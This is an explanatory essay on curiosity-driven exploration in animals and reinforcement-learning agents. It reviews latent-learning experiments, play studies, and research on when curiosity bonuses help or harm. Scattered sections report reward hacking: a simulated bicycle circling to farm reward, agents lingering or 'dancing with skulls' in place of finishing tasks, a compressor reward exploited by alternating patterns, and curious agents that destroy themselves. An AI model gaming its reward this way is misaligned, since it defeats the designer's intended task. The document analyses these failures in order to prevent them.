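| Never | Fell slightly |
| From day 11 | Fell slightly, then sharply after the first food |

According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the late-fed rats did as well on day 12 as those that had found food every day. Ormrod (2008) adds in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques* that the late-fed rats went on to do even better.

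By day 12, both groups had run the maze 11 times. The late-fed rats had found food on only one of those runs, but they had learned about as much as the rats that found food on all 11. This is good evidence that rats can learn a maze without finding food in it. Exploring first reduced the number of rewarded runs the rats needed, but the result does not show that it reduces the total experience they need, because the rats that found food from the start learned just as quickly and ate in the meantime.

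### Was there a hidden reward?

The never-fed rats improved slightly, which suggests that something was rewarding them. *Tell me why* suggests that the reward was getting out of the maze, since the experimenters took the rats out at the end. A Q-learning agent could learn the route from this small reward alone, without learning a map, and would already know the way when food appeared in the same place. If the rats learned this way, they transferred what they learned from one rewarded task to a very similar one. The behaviourist Clark Hull similarly revised his theory to say that a small reward is enough to build the habit, and a larger one makes the animal act on it.

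Other experiments made this explanation less likely. In 1940, Claude Buxton put rats into a maze and took them out at varying points, so that no single place meant release. He later fed them in one box, then put them at the start, and they could find their way to the food. John Seward's 1949 experiment used a T-shaped maze with a different box at each end:

1. Rats explored the maze for half an hour on each of three days, without food.
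2. Seward placed each rat directly in one of the boxes, where it found food.
3. He then put it at the start and recorded which way it turned.

Most of these rats went to the correct box, whereas rats that had not explored the maze did no better than chance. No rat had ever earned food by running to the box, so the explorers had to combine what they had learned about which way led to which box with what they had learned about which box contained food. An agent uses a world model in the same way when it learns about a new reward.

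Croake concludes that latent learning is real, although not every experiment found it. Two attempts to repeat Blodgett's result failed, possibly because they used dry food instead of wet mash. Croake also counts one study of free exploration as a success, although he reports that its result was not statistically significant. Jensen (2006) complains in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* that psychology textbooks present these experiments as unequivocal proof that learning needs no reward, and wrongly say that behavioural theories cannot explain them.

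Tolman's explanation was that rats build a "cognitive map". He supported it with a separate experiment in which many rats seemed to take a shortcut they had never used. Duvelle and Grieves, in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, combined the results of later attempts and found that the shortcut finding replicates poorly. Rats may therefore learn which places follow which without knowing the maze's overall layout.

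### When exploring a maze helps most

The rats in Blodgett's experiment were hungry and had little choice about where to go. In 1931, George Haney came closer to separating exploration from the search for food. His rats could wander freely through a maze for 72 hours over four nights, and ate in their cages during the day. A comparison group spent the nights in a rectangular alley without blind alleys. When both groups then had to find food in the maze, the explorers at first made half as many errors, and they stayed ahead throughout the 18 days of testing. Because the comparison group had also spent time in an apparatus, the explorers probably did better because they knew this particular maze.

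Animals also seem to learn more without reward when they have no other pressing need. Croake reviews experiments in which rats could learn where food or water was while they didn't want it. Rats learned the location in five of the seven experiments where they were well fed and watered, but in only six of the 17 where they had some other strong need, usually hunger or thirst. He suggests that a strong need distracts rats from everything else. This count ignores the size and quality of the studies, but it is consistent with Schmidhuber's example of a baby who is neither hungry nor thirsty.

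The kind of exploration also matters. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes an experiment by Karn and Munn in which some rats explored until they reached the place where food would later be. Others explored for the same time, but the experimenters removed them from wherever they were. Both groups later learned faster than rats that had not explored, and the first group learned fastest.

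In another experiment, rats had to swim to a hidden platform. Rats that had already been on a platform in the right place found it quickly. Rats that had been on a platform in the wrong place were initially slower than rats that had never seen the pool, but they soon became faster. Their knowledge of the pool still helped them after they had unlearned the wrong location.

Menezes and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a simulated agent that learns a successor measure. Its estimates of future visits depend on how the agent behaved while exploring. If its runs usually ended at the future goal, its estimates already predict that it will end up there, so it has less to learn when the reward appears. In these experiments, though, people who knew the future goal arranged the exploration, and an animal exploring on its own doesn't have that guidance.

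The clearest evidence in mice comes from *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (Zhong, Baptista et al., 2025). Eleven mice spent ten days running through virtual corridors, without reward, past pictures they would later see in a task. Seven others ran past only striped patterns, and five saw neither. All the mice then learned to lick for water in one of two corridors.

The mice that had already seen the pictures without reward learned fastest. The other mice couldn't tell the corridors apart on the first day they had to lick for water, but all three groups did well by the fifth day of training. Because seeing striped patterns beforehand gave no such advantage, the gain came from familiarity with the pictures and not just from running in virtual corridors. Brain recordings from other mice showed similar changes in visual areas with and without reward. However, the researchers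 chose what the mice saw. The experiment therefore suggests that learning without reward can prepare mice for a task, but it did not test whether curiosity helps them find what to learn.

### Play with sticks

Free play is closer to what Schmidhuber has in mind, because the animal decides what to do. In *The Relation of Previous Experience to Insightful Problem-Solving*, Herbert Birch (1945) tested whether six young chimpanzees could rake in food that lay out of reach. Only two succeeded, and one of them already used sticks regularly. Birch then left sticks in their enclosure for three days, and the chimpanzees began to poke things with them. When he repeated the test, all six got the food within about 20 seconds.

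The chimpanzees improved greatly after play that nobody had rewarded. But Birch had no comparison group that took the test twice without playing in between, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the problem a second time.

Experiments with children in the 1970s included comparison groups. Sylva, Bruner and Genova (1976), in *The Role of Play in the Problem-Solving of Children 3–5 Years Old*, asked children to get a piece of chalk from a box they couldn't reach, which required clamping two sticks together. About 40 per cent of those who had played with sticks and clamps for ten minutes solved the problem without help. Children who had watched an adult demonstrate the principle did about as well, but only 8 per cent of those who had done neither succeeded. In 1979, Peter Smith and Susan Dutton found that play helped more than training when children had to solve a harder version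 that required three sticks.

In these experiments, the adults testing the children could know which ones had played, and might have encouraged those children more or given them better hints. *The study of play and problem solving in preschool children* (Simon and Smith, 1983) therefore used a tester who did not know, and the advantage of play disappeared. Smith and another colleague got the same result in 1987 when they retested an earlier finding that play helps children think of more uses for everyday objects.

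The children in the blind tests played for only ten minutes, whereas the chimpanzees had three days and Oudeyer's baby spends months learning to walk and push chairs. The tests therefore don't show whether longer play helps children solve problems later, but they do undermine the experiments that seemed to show a benefit after a few minutes.

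## When does curiosity slow learning or cause harm?

Ten minutes of play may not help a child, but curiosity can leave an artificial agent worse off than it would be without it. Curiosity may keep the agent from finishing a task it can already do, use up its experience on things irrelevant to the task, lead it away from a promising place that it then can't find again, or get it destroyed.

### Distraction from the task

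Suppose finishing a task gives an agent 1 point of external reward and ends the episode, while lingering gives 0.01 points of intrinsic reward per step for up to 200 steps. Lingering for all 200 steps earns 2 points, so an agent that must choose between the two will linger. If it can do both, its best plan is to put off finishing until the last moment. In either case the learning algorithm is working correctly, but the designer has given it the wrong sum to maximise.

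The total value of a curiosity bonus also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 per step that never ran out would be worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 point, the same as finishing immediately. With γ = 0.999, it would be worth 10 points.

A noisy screen can produce such a bonus indefinitely, but agents can also be distracted without noise. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with the random network distillation bonus tend to seek out danger once they have used up the easier novelty, a behavior called "dancing with skulls". When an agent is distracted during training, external reward typically levels off or falls while intrinsic reward stays high. In the grid worlds of *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, intrinsic reward with a fixed weight stayed roughly constant throughout training.

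One remedy is to fade the bonus out. Behboudian and colleagues multiply it by a number that starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0. In the lingering example, finishing immediately becomes worth more than lingering when this number drops below 0.5. When it reaches 0, only external reward counts, so the policy that earns the most reward is again the best one for the task.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, trained an agent on *Montezuma's Revenge* with a bonus that faded to zero halfway through training. Over 20 runs, the agent did well at first, but its scores fell rapidly as the halfway point approached and never recovered, apparently because it still needed the bonus. But the language models that Dai and colleagues trained did better with a fading bonus than with a constant one, so a schedule that works for one task may fail on another.

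Another remedy is to use separate policies. One explores for intrinsic reward, and the other learns from external reward alone, using recordings of both policies. The explorer can then linger without teaching the task policy to linger. From a single recording of the task being finished, the task policy can learn that finishing is worth 1 and lingering 0. But if the explorer always lingers, there may be no such recording. The task policy also has to learn the value of its own actions from data the explorer collected, which may not include those actions.

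### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that never changes which policy is best. It has the form

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before an action, s′ is the state after it, and Φ, the potential, gives every state a number. The potential works like height on a hill, in that the agent earns reward for climbing and pays it back on the way down. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recall a simulated bicycle that earned extra reward for moving towards its goal and lost nothing for moving away. It rode in small circles and could collect reward forever. With a potential and no discounting, each full circle would have earned exactly zero.

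The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards over an episode of N steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every term in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the episode never ends, the first term on the right goes to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. This lowers the value of every action in the starting state by the same amount, so the best action doesn't change. The same argument applies from any later state.

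If episodes end, the agent could gain extra reward by ending them in a state with high potential. Marek Grześ solved this in 2017 by setting the potential to zero at the final step.

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that giving an agent these extra rewards has the same effect on learning as adding the potential to its initial value estimates. This makes the guarantee less surprising, since initial estimates affect how long learning takes but not what the right answer is. But a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024). Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) write in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* that a good potential takes careful design and knowledge of the task, and nobody has that knowledge during an exploration phase.

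A curiosity bonus doesn't fit the formula directly, because a state's novelty depends on the agent's history. Forbes and colleagues' 2024 method therefore gives the bonus as usual and subtracts the total at the last step. Without discounting, an agent that lingers for 200 steps gains 2 points and then loses them, so finishing is better. The bonus still arrives early enough to guide exploration. In two kinds of small grid world, the method kept agents from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up learning.

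With discounting, the amount subtracted later to cancel a curiosity bonus has to grow exponentially with the delay. If γ is 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 0.01 at the first step of a 1,000-step episode means subtracting about 229 points at the last. Episodes in *Montezuma's Revenge* can be very long, and when Forbes and colleagues tried the method there in 2025, the agent never scored. Subtracting each bonus one step later worked better, but still significantly worse than not subtracting it.

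Their newer method changes the bonus only where it would interfere with the task. It estimates each action's external and intrinsic value separately. If an action is worse than the agent's usual behaviour by external reward alone, the method lowers the bonus just enough to keep the action worse overall. If the action is at least as good, the method raises the bonus where necessary.

A version that phased in these corrections during training scored significantly higher than the plain bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of extra reward is safe in every environment. The new method is consistent with that proof because it relies on value estimates for the agent's particular environment. Its guarantee depends on those estimates being accurate, which they are not early in training, and the evidence comes from a single game.

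### Learning the weight automatically

*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* uses a small network to set the weight of the intrinsic bonus in each state, between 0.1 and 2 times a fixed base level. The network learns to make the weighted bonus correlate with the external reward that follows. Suppose an agent finds equal novelty in a corridor and a side room, but usually reaches the goal soon after exploring the corridor and never after exploring the side room. The network will raise the weight in the corridor and lower it in the side room.

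Agents with automatic weighting learned faster and more consistently than agents with fixed weights in four of five grid worlds, with five runs in each. In two that the paper examined more closely, the weights fell towards their minimum as the agent mastered the task. In the fifth, a large empty room, automatic weighting had no clear advantage. Nearly every attempt there ended without external reward, so the bonus had almost no reward to correlate with, and the weights stayed near their starting value. Automatic weighting therefore can't help an agent find its first reward. It can also treat closeness to the goal as useful exploration, since any bonus received just before the goal will correlate with success.

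### Taking turns between curiosity and reward

Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, propose never adding the two rewards together. At each step, their agent pursues either pure curiosity or pure external reward. It seeks external reward if

R ≥ E − η

and otherwise explores. R is the last external reward, E is the value of the last information it gained, and η is a boredom threshold. If lingering is worth 0.01 and η is 0.02, the agent is already bored and turns to the task. If η is 0.005, it lingers until it has learned enough for E to drop to 0.005.

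Peterson and Verstynen prove that a more general version of this rule is optimal, but the proof needs strong assumptions:

- Information and external reward are equally important and can be compared directly. Counting a payment in cents instead of euros would multiply R by 100 and could change what the agent does.
- Curiosity is sufficient for all exploration, wherever there is something to learn.
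- Learning never has negative value, and the value of repeating the same observation falls below the threshold in a finite time.
- The task has a limited length, later rewards count in full, and the agent's last memory update can be reversed exactly.
- The agent knows the future value of both exploring and seeking reward. The working rule replaces these values with the last payoffs, so the proof does not directly cover it.

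"Optimal" also has an unusual meaning here. The agent maximises a total that counts, at each step, only the larger of the information and the external reward. The best policy by this measure may collect less external reward than another policy. Peterson and Verstynen acknowledge that they replaced an intractable problem with a related, solvable one.

In simulations of choices between options like slot machines, Peterson and Verstynen's agent matched or slightly beat agents that used random choice or added a bonus to external reward. It had a large advantage when the best option looked poor for the first 20 or so trials, a case in which the other agents did little better than chance. It was also much less sensitive to its settings. But it still needs a suitable boredom threshold, and they have no way to calculate one.

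### Effort spent on the wrong things

An agent can explore efficiently and still learn nothing useful for its task, because the bonus for a new place is the same whether the place leads to the goal or to a dead end. In the grid-world experiments on automatic weighting, an agent with the best fixed weight spread its early visits almost evenly over the whole area. This is sensible if the goal could be anywhere, but it wastes visits if every task takes place in one corner.

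A small mistake in the reward can make exploration useless. Belikov considers a designer who means to reward an agent for influencing what happens next, but instead rewards it for how closely its actions depend on where it is now. The agent can earn the full reward by always turning left in one room and right in another, even if this gives it no control over anything.

The time lost to exploring first is easiest to see when only one easy task follows. Peterson and Verstynen give the worst case for their method as T_E + T_R steps, where T_E is the time to finish exploring and T_R is the time to learn the task. If exploring takes 5,000 steps and learning the task takes 300, the agent needs 5,300 steps instead of 300.

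Exploration can also make the task harder, because unneeded skills enlarge the search. In the easier Atari games, an exploration bonus often lowered scores. Designers can't see the problem in the agent's own measurements, since its predictions keep improving and it keeps earning intrinsic reward. They can detect it by occasionally pausing exploration to train a copy of the agent briefly on a few sample tasks, alongside a fresh agent. If the copy learns no faster than the fresh agent, further exploration is hard to justify. However, the sample tasks must resemble the real ones, and the check may end exploration too early if the useful discoveries come late.

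### Losing the way back

A curious agent may fail to return to a promising area it has only partly explored, a problem that Ecoffet and colleagues, who developed Go-Explore, call detachment. It can happen because most intrinsic rewards fall as places become familiar, including places on the way to something new. Suppose two corridors lead from a hall. An agent explores 30 steps of the left one, happens to turn right on its next attempt, and spends a long time there. Once it has exhausted the right corridor, it must cross 30 steps that now give little reward to reach the new part of the left one. Its network may also have forgotten how to get there while it was learning about the right one.

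Derailment is a separate problem, in which the agent has learned a route but its random exploratory actions throw it off course. If each action has a 5 per cent chance of being random and a single random action makes the agent fail, it completes a 30-step route 21 per cent of the time and a 100-step route less than 1 per cent of the time.

During training, both problems can show up as a place or score that the agent reaches a few times and then never again. Saved copies of the policy, separate skills and Go-Explore's archive all help, because they preserve the route after it stops being novel. But a robot with an archive still has to travel the route again, which may fail if someone has moved the furniture, and there are some places it can't return to.

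### Damage that cannot be undone

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so that every mistake is reversible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They study "asymptotically optimal" agents, which eventually do as well as possible from their current situation in every environment a computer program could describe. This standard is modest, because an agent that has fallen into a trap can still meet it by doing as well as the trap allows.

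The theorem also assumes that the true environment offers no way of earning almost the maximum reward forever. Under these assumptions, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause the event or reach a point where the event is no longer accessible. Cohen and colleagues apply this to the event "the agent gets destroyed". If the agent is never destroyed, it must eventually lose any recurring opportunity to destroy itself. They call this incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world nearly always has some means of self-destruction.

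The proof rests on a possibility that the agent can never rule out:

1. Suppose that an agent keeps having the chance to jump off a roof, but stops trying after some number of jumps.
2. There is a possible world that matches everything it has seen, but in which one more jump would bring maximum reward forever.
3. The agent can't distinguish that world from its own, so it doesn't jump there either and misses the reward forever. It is therefore not optimal in every computable environment, which contradicts the guarantee.
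4. So the agent must try every course of action again and again, as long as it keeps having the chance.
5. If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying it, it survives 100 attempts with a probability of at most 37 per cent, and 1,000 attempts with a probability of at most 0.004 per cent.

Guaranteeing only that an agent performs optimally on average over time is weaker, but has nearly the same consequence. Cohen and colleagues discuss three asymptotically optimal agents, two of which explore for information gain.

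The theorem applies only to curious agents that must allow for every computable environment and never permanently give up on an option. It also sets no limit on how long destruction takes, so it could take far longer than the agent would be in practical use.

An agent can stop exploring if it accepts that it may miss something. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 but may at some unknown time switch to giving 1 from then on. If the agent initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the switch will ever happen, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises its expected average reward from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward drops to about 1 per cent. Another attempt would then have an expected value of at most 0.455, less than the safe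 action's 0.5, so the agent stops exploring.

A purely curious agent doesn't weigh the risk of harm. If it can't predict what lies beyond a cliff edge, the edge is a good place to learn, and under Peterson and Verstynen's assumption that learning never has negative value, the fall would count as a gain. Training may hide the problem. If the simulator starts a new episode after every fall, the only sign is a large number of short episodes.

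### Exploring with a mentor

Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving the exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot if the task is flying. Their agent, Mentee, estimates how much it would learn about the world and the mentor's policy by watching the mentor act for a while. The higher the estimate, the more likely it is to hand over control. The rest of the time, it picks the actions it estimates will earn the most external reward.

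Mentee's probability of asking for help provably falls to zero, because it has only a finite amount to learn, and its performance provably ends up at least matching the mentor's. This performance guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, but the agent can meet it without trying everything.

Mentee was tested in a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap. Once an agent entered a trap, it received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee received more reward than the mentor and more than the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps.

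The method needs a trustworthy mentor who knows the dangers, which limits its use in unfamiliar places. Mentee can still walk into a trap while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen. In other proposals, the agent explores in simulation or takes only actions it can probably reverse. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children, where parents try to arrange the surroundings so that a child might break an arm but not their neck.

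### When not to explore first

Several signs that an exploration phase is a poor choice are visible beforehand or in a short trial:

- **Random behaviour soon finds the reward.** If it succeeds in one attempt out of 20, the agent has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success within 60 attempts. An exploration phase of thousands of attempts can't save much of that wait.
- **The existing reward already guides the agent.** External reward rises steadily from the start of training and leads to the goal.
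- **There are too few tasks.** Learning them all from scratch would take less experience than the exploration phase itself.
- **Trial runs show no benefit.** An agent that has explored learns sample tasks no faster than a fresh one with the same practice.
- **Intrinsic reward doesn't fall with repetition.** If the agent keeps returning to one place and its predictions there have stopped improving, it is probably stuck.
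- **The agent can't keep what it finds.** It has no saved skills, model or recordings to carry into the task, or the task takes place somewhere that works differently.
- **Mistakes are permanent.** The agent has no simulator to practise in, no way to reset its surroundings and no mentor who knows the dangers.

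## How could a preference for regularities be built into a general agent?

A designer who knows roughly which tasks an agent will face can check whether exploring first is likely to be worthwhile, but the designer of a general agent doesn't know which tasks to expect. That designer can either give the agent only its external reward and let it learn whether curiosity helps, or build curiosity in from the start.

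### Agents that could discover curiosity themselves

In theory, an agent with unlimited computing power could manage without built-in curiosity. The best-known design is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the environments that best predicted the observation. It then follows the plan with the highest expected external reward across all of them.

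AIXI explores whenever it expects the knowledge to increase its total reward. Suppose it receives 0.05 points per step, and pulling a lever has a 10 per cent chance of raising this to 1 point for the next 1,000 steps. AIXI pulls the lever because doing so gives up one step's reward but adds about 95 points on average.

No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. A computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to a certain length and limits their running time. According to Schmidhuber, its running time is theoretically optimal except for a constant factor, which may be huge. Every extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs, and there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits. A computer doing 10 trillion operations per second would need 4 billion years to make one decision, even if each program took only one operation. In *Resource-Bounded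 Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*, Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues object that this exponential factor rules out timely decisions in interesting real-world settings.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine starts with an ordinary learning program and a second program that searches for proofs. Its designer supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the reward and the machine's code. When the machine finds a proof that rewriting part of its code is more useful than continuing to search, it makes the change. It could add or remove curiosity this way. But the proof has to follow from the axioms, and the designer may know little about the world the machine will face. Until it finds such a proof, the machine runs its initial program, so the designer still has to decide whether to make that program curious.

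Schmidhuber concludes that designers should build curiosity into any agent that has limited computing power and faces rare rewards, because the agent could take far too long to discover it from scratch. A further reason, which he doesn't spell out, is that an agent can't learn from external reward that exploring helps until exploring has led it to some reward, and this may never happen when rewards are rare. His conclusion depends on his assumption that learning regularities helps with later tasks.

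Even unlimited computing power does not guarantee enough exploration. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that a "dogmatic" choice of initial weights can keep an agent like AIXI from ever exploring. Suppose its present behaviour earns 0.1 points per step, and it is 99 per cent sure that doing anything else will reduce its reward to zero forever. Even if it sees a 1 per cent chance of earning 1 point per step instead, it expects only 0.01 points per step on average from trying something else, so it never tries and never finds out that it was wrong.

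*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) lists several variants of AIXI that address this, including one that seeks information and one that explores in bursts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a possible environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were real. These remedies all build in exploration and can expose the agent to irreversible damage.

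### Searching for the best reward

Designers usually reward an agent for exactly what they want it to achieve. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, tested whether a limited learner does better with a different reward. Their simulated animal lived in a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms, with boxes in two of the four corners. The boxes' positions changed between lifetimes but not within them.

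A closed box contained food. When the animal opened the box, it stayed half-open for one step, and the food escaped unless the animal ate it during that step. An open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing again at each step. Barto and colleagues measured success, which they call fitness, by the number of meals the animal ate in its lifetime. The animal learned by Q-learning.

Barto and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the animal's hunger and on the state of the boxes but not on its location. In one condition, food was available throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the other, a lifetime lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half, which resembles an exploration phase followed by a task phase. For this second condition, the table compares the best reward function they found with the best one that depended only on whether the animal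 had just eaten:

| Situation | Best reward found | Best reward based on meals alone |
|---|---|---|
| Just fed, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best reward function gave a hungry animal a slightly better reward for opening a box than for anything else. So during the 10,000 steps without food, the animal practised opening boxes and learned the way between them, and it could start eating as soon as food appeared. It ran back and forth between the two boxes, which on average took less time than waiting for one to close. When the reward was based on meals alone, the animal mostly stayed near one box and ate less over its lifetime.

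The best reward function also led to more meals when food was available from the start. Its extra rewards make up for the agent's slow learning. An agent that could work out the best behaviour immediately would need only the number of meals as its reward.

This supports building in rewards for more than the designer's measure of success, but it isn't evidence for learning progress or compression progress in particular, because neither was among the 54,000 candidates. The winning reward function rewards the animal for opening boxes, which is useful in every world the researchers sampled but would be a poor guide in a world where food grew on trees. Some of the other reward functions made the animal open boxes even more often and eat less.

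The search also takes a lot of computation. If Barto and colleagues ran every function in 200 worlds for 20,000 steps, the second condition alone took more than 200 billion steps. They compare the search to evolution, which may have made play rewarding for animals because play helped their ancestors survive. A general preference for learnable regularities could spare designers this search if it suits enough worlds.

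### Assembling a curious agent

Schmidhuber's design has five parts: a stored history, a compressor that improves, a measure of the compressor's progress, a controller that chooses actions, and a rule that combines intrinsic and external reward. Each part leaves the designer some choices.

Schmidhuber advises keeping the agent's whole history of observations, actions and rewards, since data that look like noise may turn out to be compressible later. He estimates that half the capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of sensory input at 100,000 bits per second, about the rate of a film with reasonable resolution. Steunebrink and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, later called storing everything infeasible for a machine with limited resources, noting that sensors may come to produce data faster than storage grows. A practical agent will probably have to keep only a sample, and the data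 it discards can no longer count towards its compression progress.

The **compressor** could be anything from a simple linear predictor to a large neural network, or even a three-dimensional simulation of the surroundings. For a simulation, the designer counts the bits that describe its shapes and surfaces, plus the bits needed to correct its mistakes. A more powerful compressor can find more kinds of regularity but takes longer to train. Schmidhuber therefore separates prediction, which has to keep up with incoming data, from learning, which can be much slower.

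**The measure of progress.** The agent has to test the old and new compressors on the same history, but the history keeps growing while the compressor learns. Schmidhuber therefore has the agent work on a frozen copy:

1. Copy the history up to now, say to step 50,000.
2. Count the bits that the present compressor needs for this copy.
3. Train the compressor, which may take thousands of steps.
4. Count the bits that the new compressor needs for the same copy.
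5. Pay the controller the difference and start again with the longer history.

Meanwhile the controller keeps acting, and its new observations are held for the next round. To save time, the agent can test both compressors on a sample of its history, but the sample has to include old experiences. Suppose learning either pattern A or pattern B saves 100 bits, but learning B makes the compressor forget A. If the agent tests on its full history, switching from A to B earns nothing. If it tests only on recent observations, it can earn up to 100 points each time it switches between the patterns, forever, without knowing more than one at a time.

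Because intrinsic reward shrinks as the agent learns, Schmidhuber wants the controller to observe the compressor's state as well as the world's. The reward also arrives late. If an action leads to 1,000 bits of progress 10,000 steps later, and the discount factor γ is 0.999, that progress adds only about 0.045 to the action's value.

Schmidhuber suggests telling the controller when each evaluation begins, so that it can learn which earlier actions to credit. He also suggests not discounting future rewards. Another remedy is to record how many bits the new compressor saves on each stored observation, and add those savings to the history as reward at the time of the observation. The controller can then learn from the corrected history as if the reward had come immediately.

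Schmidhuber usually adds the intrinsic reward to the external reward. Herrmann and colleagues argue that this distorts the agent's goals less than one might expect, because an agent can earn external reward for eating three times a day for as long as it lives, but earns intrinsic reward for each discovery only once. If there is a limited amount to learn, external reward eventually dominates. But it may not if the agent can always find or create something new to learn, and the designer would then have to limit the intrinsic reward or reduce it over time.

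### Preferences outside the reward

Instead of adding a reward, a designer can build the preference into the rules by which an agent accepts new skills. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, describes a system that invents its own problems. It searches through pairs, each consisting of a new task and a change to its problem-solving program, and accepts the first pair that passes three tests:

- The old program cannot solve the new task.
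- The changed program can.
- The changed program still solves every task that the system accepted earlier.

It then searches for the next pair. The search tries short descriptions and quick solutions first, so the system tends to choose the simplest problem that it cannot yet solve. A new task may also be solving an old one faster or with less memory. At first, copying an input to the output may count as a new task. Once the program can copy any input, such tasks fail the first test, and the system has to find a different kind of task.

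PowerPlay avoids the forgetting that affected the curious robot arm, because it rejects any change that breaks an old skill. However, it may have to retest all its skills for every candidate change. With 1,000 skills and 10,000 failed candidates, this could take up to 10 million tests before it learns anything new. Schmidhuber reduces the number of tests by keeping track of which parts of the program each skill uses, and retesting only the skills that a change affects.

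In the first published experiments, in 2013, a neural network learned to solve problems it had invented and often reused parts of earlier solutions. This shows that the cycle of inventing and solving problems can run. Whether the resulting skills speed up learning on tasks set by others depends on which problems the system invents, because the simplest problem it can't yet solve could be useless for those tasks.

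AERA, a system built to use its resources well, came out of a European project on machines that learn social and communication skills by observing people. It stores its knowledge as rules of the form "A leads to B". When it observes A, it predicts B, and when its goal is B, it makes A a subgoal. When a chain of rules has proved useful and reliable, AERA compiles it into faster code. Steunebrink and colleagues compare this to learning to tie shoelaces, which takes concentration at first and later becomes automatic.

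They propose that such a machine should have a drive to use less energy and time, and to describe its observations more briefly. Curiosity serves this drive because only a tested rule is safe to compile. The machine would look for rules in which its confidence is changing quickly and test them. To make room for this, they divide its activities into three kinds. It works when a user has given it a goal, plays under supervision when it has none, and "dreams" when nobody is there to supervise it, disconnecting from the world to process stored events and compile skills.

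AERA was a working prototype, but Steunebrink and colleagues acknowledge that it had no way of deciding what to explore. They explain how to add curiosity but do not test the method.

Yann LeCun, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), puts the preference in a module that learning cannot change. This "intrinsic cost" module calculates how uncomfortable the agent's state is, and the agent uses a world model to plan actions that keep discomfort low. "Intrinsic" here means built in, so the module covers needs such as energy as well as curiosity about new situations. Because the module is fixed, the agent cannot learn to ignore its needs, but it also cannot correct a badly designed form of curiosity. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments with the complete agent.

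Richard Sutton's OaK architecture (2025), short for "Options and Knowledge", leaves the main reward unchanged and builds the preference into the subproblems an agent sets itself. The agent constructs features of its experience, such as "the light is on", and learns an option for bringing about each of the most promising ones. It then learns a model of what each option leads to, plans with these models, and replaces features that turn out not to help. This deals with useless skills, since an agent would eventually drop an option for nudging blocks if it never helped. But before the agent has found any reward, it may have little basis for judging what helps. Sutton presented OaK as a research programme that depends on networks that can keep learning reliably, which he considered an unsolved problem.

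Belikov proposes a two-level agent that explores before it has any goals. At first, the lower level's reward is a mixture of learning progress, prediction error and diversity. Later, the upper level gives it target states to reach. Belikov has not yet reported results. He warns that an agent can exhaust or exploit any fixed intrinsic objective.

### Language models that set their own problems

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on problems that the models write themselves. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes a typical loop for programming:

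1. A proposer writes a short program and an input for it.
2. A computer runs the program and records the output, which is the correct answer.
3. A filter decides whether the problem is fit for training.
4. A solver tries to predict the output.
5. The solver learns from its score, and the proposer learns from a reward that depends on how the solver did.

The computer's answer provides a check on the two models, but some methods have no such check. *SPADE* (2026) describes Self-Questioning Language Models, a 2025 method in which one model receives only a topic, such as algebra, and acts as both the proposer, which writes problems, and the solver. The method treats the solver's most common answer as correct and rewards the proposer for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time. If the most common answer is wrong, the solver learns a mistake.

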